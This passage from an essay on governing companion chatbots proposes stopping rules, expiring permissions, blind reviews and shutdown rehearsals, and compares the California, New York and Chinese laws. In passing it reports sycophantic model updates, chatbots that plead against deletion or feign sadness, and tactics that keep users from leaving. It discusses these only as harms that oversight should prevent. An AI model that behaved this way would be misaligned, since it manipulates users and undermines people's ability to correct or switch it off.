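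A stopping rule works best if the provider writes it before anyone is attached to the model or knows how much money it will make. Suppose a provider can tolerate a chatbot that misses signs of crisis in 2% of the conversations that contain them, but not in 6%. The provider decides to check 300 of these conversations every week and to suspend the model if it finds 12 or more misses.

| True rate of missed signs | Expected misses in 300 conversations | Chance of 12 or more |
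|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | about 2% |
| 6% | 18 | about 95% |

The rule would almost always catch the faulty model within a week or two. But a 2% chance of a false alarm each week adds up to about one a year, so the provider might pause new sign-ups after the first bad week and check a second sample before suspending the model. It should settle these steps in advance too, because otherwise someone who wants to keep the model can always ask for one more sample.

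A rule like this catches only the fault it measures. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so stricter thresholds on its existing tests would probably not have stopped the update. Providers therefore need a way for testers to halt a launch over a problem nobody anticipated.

An organisation can also change what happens if nobody acts. In the Nao experiment, people who did nothing left the robot on. If a system's permission to run expired every month unless a named person renewed it, hesitation would lead to shutdown instead. None of the robot experiments tested this. A hospital could lose a useful system because the person who renews it is on holiday, so an expiring permission suits systems that people can safely do without for a day.

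Choosing a decision-maker who has never worked with the system removes one source of attachment, but it also removes knowledge. Before the April update, the people who had spent time talking to the model felt that something was off, while the figures looked good. An outsider who saw only the figures would have approved the update. It would be better to have testers and users supply the evidence and someone else decide. That person's pay should not depend on how much people use the product, because they would then have a commercial motive to keep the system running even if they felt no attachment to it.

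In a blind comparison, reviewers judge answers without knowing which model wrote them. This prevents them from favouring an old model out of loyalty, and could test whether GPT-4o's admirers really preferred its answers. Reviewers can still prefer flattering answers, because hiding the model's name doesn't remove the flattery. An organisation could rewrite both models' answers in the same plain style before the review to make factual errors easier to compare. Reviewers would also need to see the originals, because the rewriting would remove any faults in tone.

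Finally, an organisation can rehearse a shutdown to check whether the stop command works, whether the replacement can take over and whether staff know who is allowed to give the order. Rehearsing may also make people less uneasy. Rossmy and colleagues' participants laughed nervously much less often the second time they scolded the robot. But people who find each shutdown upsetting might come to dread the next one, and Oberlender and Erel say the effect of repeated shutdowns still needs research. Rehearsals also interrupt users, though a provider could limit the disruption by giving notice and switching off the model for a small share of users at a time.

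### What the laws in California, New York and China require

A company can abandon its own rules when they become expensive, which is a reason to put some of them into law. California, New York and China all regulate companion chatbots. Their laws mainly aim to protect users, but some provisions also affect how easily people can leave a system and how easily someone can shut it down.

| | California (SB 243) | New York (Article 47) | China (Interim Measures) |
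|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 15 July 2026 |
| Leaving a conversation | No rule | No rule | The service must stop promptly and not obstruct the user |
| Dependence | Break reminders every three hours for known minors | Notice every three hours that the user is not talking to a human | Ban on inducing dependence, and reminders every two hours |
| Closing the service | No rule | No rule | Advance notice or, if that is impossible, a prompt announcement |

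The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human, and to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Anyone harmed when an operator breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not address dependence among adults.

California has already replaced the provisions on minors with a second law, signed on 10 September 2026, that makes operators either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a minor (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Operators that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot and undergo independent audits. They must also turn off the chatbot's long-term memory for children by default. The memory rule may limit attachment more than a reminder does, since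 a chatbot that forgets its user is a poorer companion. Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027.

New York's existing law also covers adults. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and at least every three hours after that. I doubt these notices do much to reduce people's reluctance to switch a system off. They can correct the false belief that the system is human, but most people who hesitate may not hold that belief, just as participants in the virtual version of Milgram's experiment did not.

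A second New York law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), goes much further for users under 18. It bans a dozen kinds of chatbot feature for them, including outputs suggesting that the chatbot is alive or has human emotions, emotional appeals, flattery, and any claim to a personal relationship with the user. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A chatbot that begged a teenager not to delete it would almost certainly break this law. According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), the sponsor's memo describes similar behaviour, in which chatbots simulate sadness when young users cast them aside.

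New York can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Penalties can also include shutting the chatbot down, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). A shutdown order would take the decision away from a company that depends on its customers' affection, as the Italian order did with Replika.

Operators must apply the law's restrictions to every user they have not established is an adult, so many adults may get the version for children. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version's definition covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. The final law keeps a similarly broad definition but exempts systems that businesses use internally, so it wouldn't stop an AI agent at work from pleading with the employee who supervises it.

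The same law also bars chatbots from deceiving minors about their "non-sentient nature", which it treats as a fact. That is close to Suleyman's position. If a chatbot followed Schwitzgebel and Sebo's advice and told a 16-year-old that experts are unsure whether it is sentient, its operator could be at legal risk. But their paper also suggests that the state might ban the sale of emotionally misaligned AI to children while allowing clearly labelled products for adults, and New York's age limit has a similar aim.

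Both states' laws face some uncertainty. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a federal executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't override those laws the way an act of Congress could.

### China's broader rules

China's Interim Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants and customer service unless these involve such interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, shows that the measures address leaving, dependence and closure. When a user asks to leave, by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and must not prolong the conversation to keep the user there. On a plain reading, this bans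 all the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested on Jessie's users, including the fear-of-missing-out reply that people minded least.

Providers also may not pander to users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. They may not make dependence or the replacement of human contact a goal of the service. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must display a prominent reminder that the content comes from AI. The rule on dependence is hard to apply because providers have to judge when friendliness becomes excessive. The rule on leaving is much easier to check, since an inspector can say goodbye to a chatbot and see how it responds.

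Under the Measures, a Chinese provider must tell users in advance that it is closing a service, but if it can't, it may close first and publish a notice promptly. This avoids a problem with Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice, which has no stated exception for emergencies. The Measures don't specify how much notice is enough. They also seem to cover the end of a service rather than the replacement of a model within it, so they would have helped Soulmate's users more than GPT-4o's. Users also have the right to copy their chat records, which makes it easier to leave.

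Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the largest fine at about $30,000, for violations that harm someone's life or health. That is a tiny amount for a big company, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Companies probably comply because of the threat of closure.

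The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the Measures define key concepts poorly and use too simple a standard to identify vulnerable people. They want providers to consider users' mental state as well. That would cover more of the people GPT-4o's routing was meant to protect, but providers would have to monitor users' mental health. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (2026) compares an earlier draft of the Measures with the first New York and California laws. Xin concludes that the American laws leave the relationship largely to the user's choice and intervene mainly over suicide and self-harm, while China's approach treats users as vulnerable and regulates the relationship itself.

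Under the Chinese rule most relevant to correction, a provider that discovers a major safety risk in its service must respond with measures such as restricting functions or suspending the service, and must keep records of what it did. Users' attachment does not excuse the provider from acting. But the provider still has to discover the risk and recognise it as major, and a company whose customers love a faulty chatbot has little commercial reason to look for such risks.
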